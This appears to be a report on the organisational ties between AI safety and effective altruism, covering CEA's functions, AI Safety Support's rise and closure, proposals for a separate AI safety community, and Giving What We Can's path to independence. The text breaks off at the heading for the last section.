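# Separate organisations for AI safety and effective altruism: the proposals and the precedents

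## How AI safety came to share organisations with effective altruism

Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good, then put money or working time into them. EA is a general approach to choosing among problems, whereas AI safety is a field that works on one problem, preventing harm from artificial intelligence. The two have overlapped a great deal since the early 2010s. Many people came to AI safety through EA, met at EA conferences, received grants from EA funders and worked in charities that also housed EA projects. Since 2021 several people have proposed that AI safety should have its own community-building organisations, and some now exist.

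### The movement and the field

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011. In 2009 the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Both projects wanted to pay staff, so their organisers set up an umbrella charity for both. According to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*, seventeen members voted on its name and chose "Centre for Effective Altruism". The organisers did not plan a public role for the charity, but "effective altruism" caught on as the name of the movement. The umbrella charity renamed itself Effective Ventures in 2022, and "Centre for Effective Altruism" (CEA) now means only the organisation that supports the EA community.

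Effective altruism does not prescribe a cause. In the movement's first survey, in 2014, respondents could choose several causes. Some 71 per cent supported work on global poverty, and 54 per cent chose at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects).

People disagree about how much "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) reports that definitions often limit the field, explicitly or implicitly, to catastrophic harm from future systems, and argues against drawing a sharp line between catastrophic and other harms. The narrower usage fits the community that grew up around EA, which includes most of the organisations in the later sections. Its technical researchers study questions such as how to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily check, or how to stop a system from finding loopholes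 in the goal its designers set. Others study government policy. A third kind of work, field-building, brings people and money into the field, and AI safety and EA have shared more in this work than in the other two.

### Why AI safety grew inside EA

AI safety is older than effective altruism (EA). *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. He first meant to build a safe advanced AI, and the institute only later turned to the dangers that such a system would pose. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2012. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to a much wider audience. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards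 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) likewise traces the field's origin to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits EA with a heavy influence on its later course.

That influence began with personal contact. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director from 2011 to 2015, with improving its relations with the young EA community. Staff from MIRI, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the charity evaluator GiveWell attended the first EA Summit, a week-long meeting in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2013. In the 2014 survey, MIRI ranked fourth among charities, behind three that GiveWell recommended for work on poverty and disease.

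Large grants came later, after Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's founders, changed his mind. In 2011 he explained that he would not recommend a grant to Yudkowsky's institute because he saw few people with relevant knowledge endorsing it, even though he agreed with many of its most controversial views. By 2015 he was leading Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), which reversed its position on both MIRI and AI safety. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) attributes the reversal to Karnofsky's conclusion that no academic discipline could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on risks from advanced AI, so there was nobody better informed to defer to. By the paper's count, Open Philanthropy then directed more than $270 million to safety-focused AI research between 2016 and 2023,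 including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

This absence of an established field is the main reason AI safety grew inside EA and global health did not. The contrast is clear in the interviews from both areas that Taillandier and her co-authors drew on. Alan Fenwick, a professor of tropical parasitology at Imperial College London, founded the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative in 2002 to treat a parasitic disease with known drugs. GiveWell and Giving What We Can listed it as a top charity in 2011, and donations followed. The treatment, the specialists and the charity already existed when EA supporters began to fund the work. One interviewee compared EA's part in such work to managing a supply line. In AI safety, EA organisations saw producing expertise as the main task, so they had to find people, train them and persuade them that the work was a career.

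EA is also much smaller than the global health field. In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a forum discussion from about 2023, one commenter compared EA's 2021 spending on global health, about $400 million, with nearly $70 billion of international health aid that year, but called the comparison crude. Another pointed out that it omits other development aid and poorer countries' own spending, which would make EA's share even smaller. By either measure, someone can work on malaria for a whole career with colleagues who have never heard of EA.

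The same discussion treats animal welfare as a cause that existed before EA and independently of it. That is true of the animal movement as a whole, but less true of some of its newer branches. In cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, one of Taillandier and colleagues' interviewees guessed that between 20 and 40 per cent of the community were effective altruists. This is only one person's guess, but it suggests that the important distinction is between old fields and new ones, because people in a field without its own institutions use those of whichever group takes an interest first.

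AI safety had few institutions other than EA's to draw on. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still described it as a nascent research community with no independent conference, though the large machine-learning conferences had begun to hold regular workshops on the subject. EA already had conferences and grant-making funds. Longterm Wiki's *CEA History*, a copy of CEA's own chronology, dates the EA Global conferences to 2015 and EA Funds to 2017. One of those funds, the Long-Term Future Fund, became a source of money for AI safety projects.

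A student's route into AI safety could pass through EA at nearly every step. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an imagined undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows web forum debates about how to do the most good, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. The paper argues that the communities interested in EA, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single AI safety community, which sustains itself through forums and careers advice as well as research. This is an interpretation based on four areas of activity, and the paper deliberately leaves out the researchers in "AI ethics" who work on present-day harms. It is persuasive about how people entered the field, but it does not establish that everyone in AI safety accepted EA's ideas. In the forum discussion, one commenter with experience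 of both reported that many "EA" safety workers simply wanted to avert a near-term threat.

Some people in AI safety have since loosened their ties to effective altruism too. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once identified as effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety.

### What the Centre for Effective Altruism does

The proposals in the next section often call for "a CEA for AI safety", so it helps to know what the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) does. CEA's *What is CEA?* lists six kinds of work, which the table shows with recent figures. The figures come from CEA's *CEA is growing again*, which reviews the calendar year 2025, and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025.

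| Function | What it involves | Recent scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | EA Global, for people already committed to acting on EA ideas, and EAGx, a series that local organisers help to run | 2,943 people at EA Global and 3,238 at EAGx or similar events | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Group support | Money, training and advice for the organisers of student and city groups | Over 100 university groups; 13 city or national organisers | Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) |
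| Forum and other online work | The EA Forum, an introductory website, a newsletter and courses | 11,419 people who logged in to the forum; 769 course graduates | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Complaint handling ("community health") | Help with interpersonal problems and conflicts, and advice on good norms | Advice to over 70 organisers of groups and projects | Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) |
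| Communications | Work with journalists and advice to people who speak about EA in public | About 4 per cent of spending, including marketing | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Grants | EA Funds, which pays for projects on poverty, animal welfare, the EA community and the long-term future | Part of CEA's operations since 2025 | Centre for Effective Altruism |

CEA's operations cost $21.8 million in 2025, not counting the grants that EA Funds paid out. None of this work is research on AI or malaria. A "CEA for AI safety" would therefore do some or all of these jobs for people who work, or might work, on AI safety. It would not be a laboratory or a lobby group. Unlike CEA, it would not need to introduce newcomers to a general way of comparing causes.

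Most of these jobs are useful to any field, and a single organisation can do them for several fields at once, though with some disadvantage to each. Two anecdotes from the forum discussion illustrate this. A person who works on global health asked the organisers of an EA Global conference in Boston whether it would be worth attending, and learned that about 10 per cent of attendees would share that focus. That was enough, but the person said that half as many would have raised doubts. Another person, at EA Global in London in 2023, had completed an AI safety fellowship without realising that the conference covered AI safety, and found out only when somebody suggested going. Such anecdotes cannot show how many people stay away, but they do show that an event's name affects who attends.

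### Four things to share or keep separate

Organisations can share a name, management, a legal entity or a source of money. These four categories are this report's own, and later sections use them to compare cases.

An organisation's name is how it presents itself to applicants, donors and the press. An organisation is separate in name if it avoids the words "effective altruism" and the brand of any EA organisation, regardless of who runs or funds it. Management covers who appoints the director and who decides on strategy, hiring and budget. Two teams under one chief executive share management even if they have different names and rarely meet.

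The legal entity is the registered charity or company that employs the staff, signs the contracts, holds the bank account and answers to the regulator. The source of money is whoever pays most of the bills, and AI safety and EA have overlapped especially closely in their funding. The EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* records that by August 2022 CEA had received over $34.7 million from Open Philanthropy, which was also a leading funder of AI safety. CEA had received nearly $14 million more from the Future Fund, a grant-maker that depended on the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and dissolved after FTX went bankrupt later that year.

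An organisation can be separate in some of these ways and not others, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a university runs an AI safety fellowship called Northgate. Its website does not mention EA, and most of its applicants know nothing about the movement. However, Northgate's director reports to the head of an EA organisation, the same charity employs both teams, and one foundation funds both. Northgate has its own name but shares its management, legal entity and funding with the EA organisation. If the charity got into legal trouble, Northgate would too, which would surprise its fellows. Now suppose that Northgate registers its own charity and appoints its own board. It would gain two more kinds of separation, but both organisations would still shrink if the foundation lost interest in this sort of work.

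So there is often no single answer to whether a project is independent of EA. For example, a change that protects its reputation may not affect its finances.

### Fiscal sponsorship and spin-outs

Northgate's first arrangement is a common one called fiscal sponsorship. An existing charity lends a project its legal status and administration, so that the project can accept donations and begin work. Running a charity takes a board, accounts, tax filings and a payroll, which is a lot of work for three people starting a project. Adler & Colvin's *What Is Fiscal Sponsorship?* (2012), a law firm's explanation, warns that the term has no single legal definition and that people sometimes use it incorrectly. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors, an American association, describes the two most common models.

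In comprehensive sponsorship, the project becomes a programme of the sponsor, which carries all legal responsibility for it and its employees. The project may have its own website, director and reputation, but it "has no separate legal existence", according to TSNE's *Comprehensive Fiscal Sponsorship*. In a pre-approved grant relationship, the project is a separate entity responsible for its own tax reporting and liabilities, and the sponsor receives donations and grants them to the project.

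Fiscal sponsorship benefits both the project and the sponsor. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) lists lighter administration and greater credibility with donors among the benefits to the project. The sponsor earns a fee and advances its own mission. But an American sponsor can lose its tax exemption if it supervises a project poorly and the project spends money on something that is not charitable, so a careful sponsor keeps some oversight of its projects. The trustees of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) delegated day-to-day operations to each project's director but kept the governance of the charity for themselves. Its projects therefore had a good deal of managerial independence within a shared legal entity, for as long as the trustees agreed.

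Under comprehensive sponsorship, all of a sponsor's projects are part of the same legal entity, so a debt or a regulator's inquiry that begins with one project can affect the others.

A project leaves this arrangement through a spin-out. Its leaders register a new entity with its own board, and that entity takes over the staff, contracts and money that the sponsor held for the project. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities that help animals, began within CEA and became an independent charity in 2013. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research and training organisation, completed its spin-out from Effective Ventures in the UK on 15 November 2024. It had its own name and director well before then. The spin-out made it a separate legal entity, which does not by itself change who funds it.

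## Proposals for a Centre for Effective Altruism for AI safety

The comparison with CEA goes back at least to David Nash's *Ecosystems vs Projects in EA Movement Building* (February 2021), a short forum post. Nash, an EA community organiser, wrote that "there is no CEA for people working on AI safety". He wrote that such a body would create websites, discussion platforms and conferences, connect people with mentors, and survey members. A newsletter, a forum and some Facebook groups already existed, but mostly as separate projects.

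Nash used "ecosystem" to mean an organisation that connects the people in a field with one another and with ideas and resources, and that may help them start further organisations. His examples included Rotary International and CEA. He thought AI safety lacked one because research organisations rarely make coordination a priority, and because people may assume that one of the larger organisations is already doing it. He expected most of the benefit to come indirectly, from the projects that members of the network would start. Such an organisation will therefore find it hard to show donors what it has achieved.

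Nash also gave reasons against his idea. A single very good project might do more than a coordinating body. An organiser who misjudged the existing community would probably fail, since established organisations have to accept the newcomer. Separation could also make a cause less visible. If animal advocates had their own forum, they might post less on the EA Forum, where people who had not yet chosen a cause would see their posts. Nash used AI safety as his example of a wider problem, and his list of gaps included global development, lawyers, journalists and religious groups. He was not asking AI safety to leave EA.

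Two people from AI Safety Support, a small organisation, replied within about a day. JJ Hepburn wrote that the description sounded just like their work, and Linda Linsefors said they were "literally doing all these things". Linsefors did not blame Nash for missing them, because she herself had never heard of one of the EA networks on his list. People had urged her to join the chat group for organisers of EA groups, but she never felt she belonged there because her work was so different from theirs.

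Linsefors added that CEA had told her privately that it was not focusing on projects like hers. Another commenter, Alex HT, then cited CEA's public post *Things CEA is not doing* (2021), which had appeared less than four weeks before Nash's piece. It lists community building for AI safety, animal advocacy and biosecurity among the work that CEA was "not actively focusing on", with a small exception for group leaders who wanted help with a fellowship or workshop on one cause. CEA cited limited resources and did not claim that AI safety belonged elsewhere. It thought that good projects in these areas would probably be valuable and encouraged other people to start them, but warned that careless ones could damage EA's reputation and said that it probably could not help much.

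### AI Safety Support, 2020 to 2023

Hepburn and Linsefors launched a website in May 2020 and registered an association in Australia that October. In its launch post of November 2020, AI Safety Support offered help to researchers who were early in their careers or moving in from other fields. Twice a month it held a three-and-a-half-hour online Discussion Day, with a talk on current research followed by small-group conversation, at alternating times to suit different continents. It kept a calendar of other people's events and a list of study guides and research agendas. A new mentoring scheme accepted mentors from third-year doctoral students upwards, reasoning that they were already fairly senior in such a young field. The organisation was also helping to grow the AI Alignment Slack, a chat group created by Andrei Alexandru. ("Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals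 people intend.) The EA Forum's entry *AI Safety Support* also lists a May 2021 post by Linsefors on the answers to a survey about obstacles to AI safety careers.

Linsefors's claim was broadly right, though an online discussion is a modest substitute for a conference like EA Global. The operation was also fragile, because two people were spending most of their working time on it and living on donations, and a large gift had failed to arrive on time before the launch post went out.

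AI Safety Support had its own name, management and legal entity, but its funding was less independent. The later Forum entry *AI Safety Support (Organisation)* lists $425,000 in grants by July 2022: $200,000 each from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds. Just over half of the money came from the Future Fund and EA Funds, which both had close ties to EA, and the Future Fund collapsed with FTX later that year.

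According to the same entry, the organisation ended in July 2023. Hepburn announced an "indefinite pause" and explained in replies to readers that AI Safety Support had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application, and that Hepburn was burnt out. By then even a full grant would not have helped, because Hepburn did not want to be in charge when the money next ran low.

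A few weeks before the announcement, Hepburn had spoken to a donor who could have funded a whole year. The donor held back because the Long-Term Future Fund had not yet decided. Assuming that the Fund had plenty of money, the donor took the delay as a sign that its managers had concerns about the project. A few days after announcing the pause, Hepburn learned that the Fund was short of money and that its managers would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below their normal standard, so the delay was a mildly good sign. We have only Hepburn's account of these conversations, but it describes a plausible way for one fund to influence much more money than it hands out, because other donors treat its delays as a judgement on the project.

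Arkose, a later organisation, advised machine-learning professionals considering AI safety and held calls with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025. It reported that 78 per cent said the first call had accelerated their involvement, though only about half of participants gave feedback straight after that call. It too closed, for lack of money, after applying to all the major funders of AI safety field-building and receiving little or no feedback.

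Much of AI Safety Support's work continued under other people. The Australian charity kept supporting several projects, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* records a grant to it for two rounds of MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. Hepburn went on to Ashgro, an American charity that acts as fiscal sponsor for AI safety projects. AISafety.com's *Founder Toolkit* still listed Ashgro in April 2026. Volunteers at Alignment Ecosystem Development had already built a public list of training programmes from AI Safety Support's database, according to *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. Linsefors maintained the old resources page and was still updating it in December 2024, according to *Lots of Links*. She referred confused newcomers to AI Safety Quest, another volunteer project.

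However, nobody took over the whole job. One commenter on the closing announcement stressed how much AI Safety Support had helped people without connections to the field's inner circles by giving them somebody friendly to talk to who knew which programmes existed.

### A centre for every cause

Nash had made a broader proposal in June 2022, while AI Safety Support was still running. *Effective Altruism as Coordination & Field Incubation* (Nash, 2022) proposed that each cause have its own version of CEA. The idea grew out of *Community vs network* (Nash, 2019), which objected to the "funnel" model, where people hear about EA, learn more and become steadily more involved until they end up inside the movement. In the 2022 version, people use EA's ideas and contacts to choose a cause, then move on to the field that works on it. EA itself would consist of research on which causes matter, general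 movement building, and services that several fields can use, while an AI safety laboratory would belong to the AI safety field.

One of his arguments for this was that the best strategy for growing EA is unlikely to also be the best for growing AI safety, biosecurity and animal welfare. Another was that leading people to a cause through a chain of ideas loses some of them at every step. For example, a person might accept effective altruism, then longtermism (the view that the long-term future deserves much more weight in our decisions), then the importance of existential risk, and only then consider biosecurity. If four in five people accepted each of the first three steps, to use an invented figure, only about half would reach the end. The others may include people who would gladly have worked on pandemics without any of the philosophy.

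Nash's main argument was that organisations working on one cause give community building a low priority. In his experience, they put research first, communications or lobbying second, and community building third or fourth, and might hold a conference every few years. He thought a third priority often goes badly or does not happen at all, and that CEA had helped EA grow because movement building was its first priority.

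EA conferences would then mainly serve people who had not chosen a cause, along with those who could help them choose and a few representatives of each field. People who had settled on AI safety would go to a specialist conference, where speakers could skip introductory material. Nash did not want to duplicate what large fields already had, but he pointed out that global development has thousands of conferences and none about its overlap with EA.

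He then asked who handled donations, careers and coordination for each cause. For AI alignment, he listed AI Safety Support under careers, even though its staff had told him a year earlier that they did everything on his list. The only organisation he could name for coordination was the Future of Life Institute, which had held some small conferences and had a wider remit than AI. He did not explain the choice. He wrote that money was probably not much of an issue, because good alignment projects did not seem hard to fund. AI Safety Support closed thirteen months later, after FTX had gone bankrupt.

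In a comment on the post, Chris Leong said he had noticed a lot of enthusiasm for AI safety field-building at that year's EA Global in London. He favoured having people who could build a community around what AI safety needs, without having to compromise between causes. To keep such a community from becoming insular, he suggested that its conferences have booths for other EA causes.

### MacAskill and Barnes in 2023

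Nash wanted separate organisations so that the fields could grow. William MacAskill made a similar proposal out of concern for EA, in reply to *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, a 2023 post by a former president of Columbia University's EA group. In his first year, the organiser had gone to a retreat where almost everybody told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he came home agreeing. He later decided he had been unable to assess the arguments. Nearly every highly engaged student he knew had converged on AI safety, whether or not they had a background in AI.

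MacAskill recognised the problem and had felt social pressure himself, including pressure to give high estimates of the risk from AI. He added that local groups can count new AI safety researchers much more easily than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. His "major best guess" at a remedy was that AI safety "should have its own movement, separate from EA", since it was now big enough and attracting so much attention. Global health and farm animal welfare already had movements outside EA. With separate infrastructure for AI, EA could go back to asking how to do the most good and offer a range of answers.

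He wanted significantly more resources for AI safety but feared that it would "end up eating EA". He thought a broad EA would keep its value if AI progress slowed, if the problem stopped being neglected, or if the case for AI safety proved wrong in important ways. On this view, EA is partly insurance against having backed the wrong cause, and it offers little protection if everyone in the movement has already moved to AI.

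In September 2023 Tom Barnes proposed a third version when he opened the discussion *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. He had been filling in a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who lead EA organisations. Barnes drew EA and AI safety as overlapping circles and preferred each to grow into new territory rather than into the other. AI safety would grow among people who already work in AI and machine learning, while EA would grow in other causes and as a movement around its own general ideas. He called this "rough speculation". The forum's organisers also asked 54 AI safety experts how EA and AI safety should relate, and 19 answered.

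A new organisation could fulfil one of the three proposals without fulfilling them all. For example, a new charity might run an annual AI safety conference in London that avoids the words "effective altruism" but is paid for by an EA funder and attended mostly by people from EA student groups. Nash would have his coordinating body, and MacAskill would have part of what he wanted, because EA's own conferences would have more room for other causes. The charity would not advance Barnes's proposal, which depends on persuading machine-learning researchers, because it would draw on the same people as before. A new organisation may help to persuade those researchers but cannot guarantee it.

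None of the three proposals discussed legal entities or who would fund a separate AI safety movement, although AI Safety Support had closed that summer for lack of funding.

Michael Plant, replying to Barnes, doubted that anyone needed to plan the separation. He compared EA to a university, where people come to learn what their options are, then graduate and work elsewhere. He thought AI safety would form its own ecosystem in time, and new people would keep coming to EA. Nash, by contrast, had predicted that coordination would be neglected unless someone made it their first priority.

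### Objections and replies

The most direct objection to MacAskill came from a commenter below his own comment, who had come to AI safety through EA principles and thought that EA could not "carve" the cause out without denying how people like them had reached it. The commenter saw EA's early concern about AI risk as evidence that its principles and its way of building a movement work, and wanted EA to reinvest in the fundamentals. The commenter had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops were as intense as the Columbia retreats but taught methods of thinking and, in the commenter's experience, never pushed participants towards AI safety.

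Somebody else replied that separation would in practice mean AI safety conferences, university groups and local meet-ups, whose members would overlap heavily with EA's at first and diverge over time. The objector then narrowed the complaint, saying that people convinced by the AI case alone were welcome to build their own movement, but that it made no sense for EA to spend its scarce organisers and money on building it for them.

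The narrower version seems right to me about the downside, but it doesn't count against Barnes's proposal. The original version is weaker, because a person can reach AI safety through EA and then work in an organisation that never mentions EA, just as a doctor can choose medicine for religious reasons and work in a secular hospital. A different problem for MacAskill is that, if the Columbia organiser was right that the most engaged students had nearly all converged on AI safety, a separate movement would take many of EA's most active members with it.

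Another participant worried about intellectual diversity, because people who disagree about causes still talk to each other at EA conferences, and separate events might end that. Someone replied that a decent proportion of AI safety people would keep coming to EA events anyway. In the discussion that Barnes began, one researcher wanted the communities to overlap more, and gave the example of an essay in progress on what advanced AI would mean for animals. Few people in AI safety would write such an essay if people in the field had never met animal advocates.

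But several people in the *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* discussion thought that staying together also reduced diversity, because AI's growing share of EA was driving others away. People in global health can leave easily, and one commenter had heard some of them wonder at conferences whether EA was still for them. Another said that job-seekers who see most of the funding going to AI may switch to it out of necessity rather than conviction. Someone suggested checking whether people in global health were attending fewer EA Global conferences or returning less often, but nobody in the thread had the figures, so the claim rested on impressions.

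*CEA Should Invest in Helping Altruists Navigate Advanced AI* instead proposes putting more AI work inside CEA. A commenter raised the same concern in reply, that this would weaken the sense of belonging of members who work on other causes, a problem that a separate AI centre would avoid.

One objection comes from an older EA Forum thread on whether EA should have a community at all. A participant opposed making AI safety a separate academic discipline, citing cybersecurity, where, in this person's view, engineers build dangerous systems and security specialists later patch the most obvious holes. Safety researchers cut off from the people who design AI systems could end up in the same position. The participant wanted to promote AI safety as a cause without a community attached, and to educate machine-learning researchers without asking them to join a group whose other goals they might not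 share.

This counts against a self-contained AI safety movement and in favour of Barnes's position. It is weak evidence on whether AI safety should leave EA, because a field can separate from EA and remain just as far from machine learning. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives some evidence of that distance. It describes a "parallel universe" for sharing knowledge that the AI safety community built outside academic publishing, and attributes this largely to speed. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that somebody who expects transformative systems within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. A new name or charity would not relieve that time pressure.

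In the older thread, another participant agreed about cybersecurity and added that safety techniques must become popular and uncontroversial if every developer is to adopt them, but that researchers may dismiss them as "that weird idea coming from EA/rationalist folks". (The rationalists are an overlapping community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing.) The participant suggested that looser ties to EA might make it easier to publish alignment papers at the main machine-learning conferences, but did not want a complete break, since EA donors could still fund research and EA ideas could still lead people to it. The main reply was that EA had been a surprisingly successful source of talent, and that a field so short of people should keep recruiting in several ways.

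It is hard to say how many people the link with EA deters, since those it puts off are not on the EA Forum to report it. In 2023 Nash thought, based on anecdotes, that AI safety might have missed chances to grow because it lacked a larger separate identity. University groups give slightly better evidence. *AI Safety Field Building vs EA CB*, from the same year, reports that at universities which had put substantial effort into both kinds of group, the AI safety groups drew more engagement, and from students with more relevant skills. But this is an organiser's comparison of groups that also differed in other ways, and ChatGPT's release the year before may have raised interest in AI safety. In *Why EA Community building* (2023), Gledhill welcomed the new groups and hoped to share data with them, but argued that EA community building remained the right choice for a significant number of people.

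One commenter on Barnes's post thought that growing interest in AI safety was already resolving the question. Six months earlier, the commenter wrote, "high hundreds" had been a fair estimate of the number of people working on AI safety. Governments had since taken an interest, and the British taskforce and related groups alone must have hired a hundred people. The commenter concluded that AI safety would stop depending on EA organisations to tell people to work on it, and that it would then not need to be an EA priority.

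### Who does this work in 2026

CEA has not taken on this role. Its strategy for 2025 and 2026 takes a principles-first approach, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. MacAskill has since moved on to a different question. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urges EA to take up problems of advanced AI beyond traditional AI safety.

Yet most of what Nash listed in 2021 now exists, spread across many organisations. The closest to a central one is AISafety.com, a directory that Alignment Ecosystem Development maintains. Its home page, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, links to events, communities and a map of organisations. Søren Elverlin paid for the original site and volunteers did much of the work, according to the credits in *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety*. When a reader raised the idea of an equivalent for EA, Bryce Robertson, who runs Alignment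 Ecosystem Development, could name only EA's introductory website as something similar, and he offered to share the map's code.

Specialist organisations have taken on other functions. MATS's *Financial Transparency* explains that MATS became an independent charity in 2024. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, publishes the *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026), which has reached its 85th issue. Surveys remain the weakest part, with different organisations running their own. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio ran separate surveys of alignment researchers and the EA community, which received about 375 responses in total. Nash's 2022 definition of coordination added support for local groups. Kairos, a spin-out from CEA, now provides this support to AI safety student groups.

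The table follows the list in Nash's 2021 post and includes the newsletters, directories and job boards he mentioned later in it. For each item, it compares what AI Safety Support offered with the main provider in 2026. A selective programme has replaced an open scheme that would try to match anyone with a mentor. The job listings still come from 80,000 Hours, which began inside EA.

| Function | AI Safety Support's version | Main provider in 2026 | Source for 2026 provider |
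|---|---|---|---|
| Website | List of study guides and research agendas | AISafety.com | *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* |
| Discussion platform | Help with growing the AI Alignment Slack | AI Alignment Slack, still the largest live chat group | *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* |
| Conferences | Two online Discussion Days a month | Various organisers; one example is the free Technical AI Safety Conference in Oxford, May 2026 | *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* |
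| Mentors | Matching scheme open to all | MATS | MATS |
| Surveys | Survey on obstacles to careers, 2021 | Nobody in particular; one-off surveys such as AE Studio's in 2024 | AE Studio |
| Newsletter | Monthly list of events | Center for AI Safety | Center for AI Safety |
| Directories | Calendar of online events | AISafety.com's map and lists of communities and events | *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* |
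| Job board | None at launch | 80,000 Hours, which also supplied AISafety.com's listings | *AISafety.com Resources for AI Safety* |

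## Giving What We Can: from founding project to independent charity

Giving What We Can has tried most of the arrangements that people propose for AI safety. It began in 2009, joined a shared legal umbrella in 2011, came under CEA's management in 2016, got its own director again in 2020 and became a separate legal entity in August 2024. Its published figures on pledges and spending show what happened around each change, but are less useful for explaining why it happened.

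### Its own team under an umbrella, 2009 to 2016

Giving What We Can started with 23 members, who promised to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. The lifetime version of this promise, now called the 10% Pledge, is still the organisation's main programme. According to CEA's review of 2020, the median member reported donating 1 per cent of their income before signing and 10 per cent afterwards.

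When MacAskill and his colleagues started 80,000 Hours in 2011, they kept it separate from Giving What We Can. MacAskill explained in *Some organisational changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism* (2016) that they expected 80,000 Hours to be more controversial because of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate more. They also thought careers advice and donating would appeal to different people, and wanted each team to concentrate on its own project.

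The two projects shared a legal entity and, later, a central team that handled operations for all the projects within it, but they were otherwise run separately. Giving What We Can had its own executive director, Michelle Hutchinson, and sent its mid-year update to its own advisory board.

MacAskill called this a "federal" model. Separate teams could experiment with different ideas and cultures and choose their own messages and audiences. Some donors wanted to fund only one of the projects, so having several could bring in more money. Nash later made a similar case for giving each cause its own organisation.

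### Part of CEA, 2016 to 2020

In July 2016 CEA merged four of its five teams, including Giving What We Can, under MacAskill as chief executive. Only 80,000 Hours stayed autonomous. MacAskill explained that outsiders had begun to treat the projects as one organisation because "effective altruism" had caught on as a name. CEA could also attract money and staff more easily, so it had less need of separate projects to bring them in. Giving What We Can and another team were both trying to help local groups, which confused staff, donors and the groups themselves. A committee of project leaders made the decisions that affected everyone, and this often felt slow and bureaucratic. MacAskill also had more time to run CEA, because the publicity for his book had died down and his university had reduced his teaching.

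Giving What We Can kept its name, pledge and website, but lost its director and some of its separate work. CEA planned to encourage new local groups to call themselves EA groups, the name most founders already preferred, though they could still choose the older one. In global health, it would recommend GiveWell's top charities instead of maintaining Giving What We Can's own overlapping list. The research team would move to advising major donors.

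In a June 2017 post for Giving What We Can (2017), Julia Wise introduced herself as its new president. She kept her existing job as community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). CEA's *Mistakes we've made* describes her other duties as full-time and reports that CEA gave Giving What We Can relatively little staff time after the merger. The pledge sign-up form was broken for two weeks in 2017. After CEA updated the system for recording donations, members went more than a year without being able to enter recurring gifts. CEA concluded that these problems "likely caused slower growth" in pledges and donations than a dedicated team could have achieved.

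CEA had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failure, so the account is credible. Giving What We Can's *Our mistakes* repeats it in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent support. But "likely" is a judgement, and nobody knows how many more people a dedicated team would have signed up. CEA also had other problems. It had five chief executives or executive directors between 2016 and 2019, and at the start of 2019 its 20 staff were running about ten substantial projects. A more stable organisation might have looked after Giving What We Can better. Still, the merger made the neglect easier, because Giving What We Can no longer had a full-time director whose job was to object when staff went elsewhere.

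### Its own director again, from 2020

For 2020, CEA planned to consider how to spin off Giving What We Can and EA Funds so that it could concentrate on fewer things. Those two projects raised or distributed money, while CEA's other projects built a community. CEA looked for somebody to lead an independent Giving What We Can and hired Luke Freeman in July 2020. In October he passed his probation and began reporting to CEA's board instead of its executive director, Max Dalton. CEA still provided the legal entity and operational support, but Giving What We Can would raise its own money from 2021.

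Giving What We Can cost only $61,000 to run in 2020, with one full-time employee from the third quarter, and its budget for 2021 was $246,000. Even so, 623 people took the lifetime pledge between January and October 2020, 77 per cent more than in the same months of 2019. In Freeman's first three months, people pledged at three times the rate of a year earlier.

Those three months mostly came before the new director began reporting to the board, so the first jump in pledges came after Giving What We Can had a full-time leader but while CEA still managed it. The prospect of independence may have helped CEA to recruit him, since it had planned the job with independence in mind. CEA gave him a significant share of the credit, but also mentioned the general growth of EA and a podcast on which the writer Sam Harris had discussed the pledge.

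From late 2021, Giving What We Can took over the donation platform from EA Funds, and Giving What We Can (2022) reported launching a rebranded version in April 2022. When its umbrella organisation changed its name that September, Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022) assured donors that its brand and mission would stay the same. However, donors would now see "Effective Ventures Foundation" as the legal name when they paid, which might have confused those who had never heard of the parent organisation.

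### Leaving Effective Ventures

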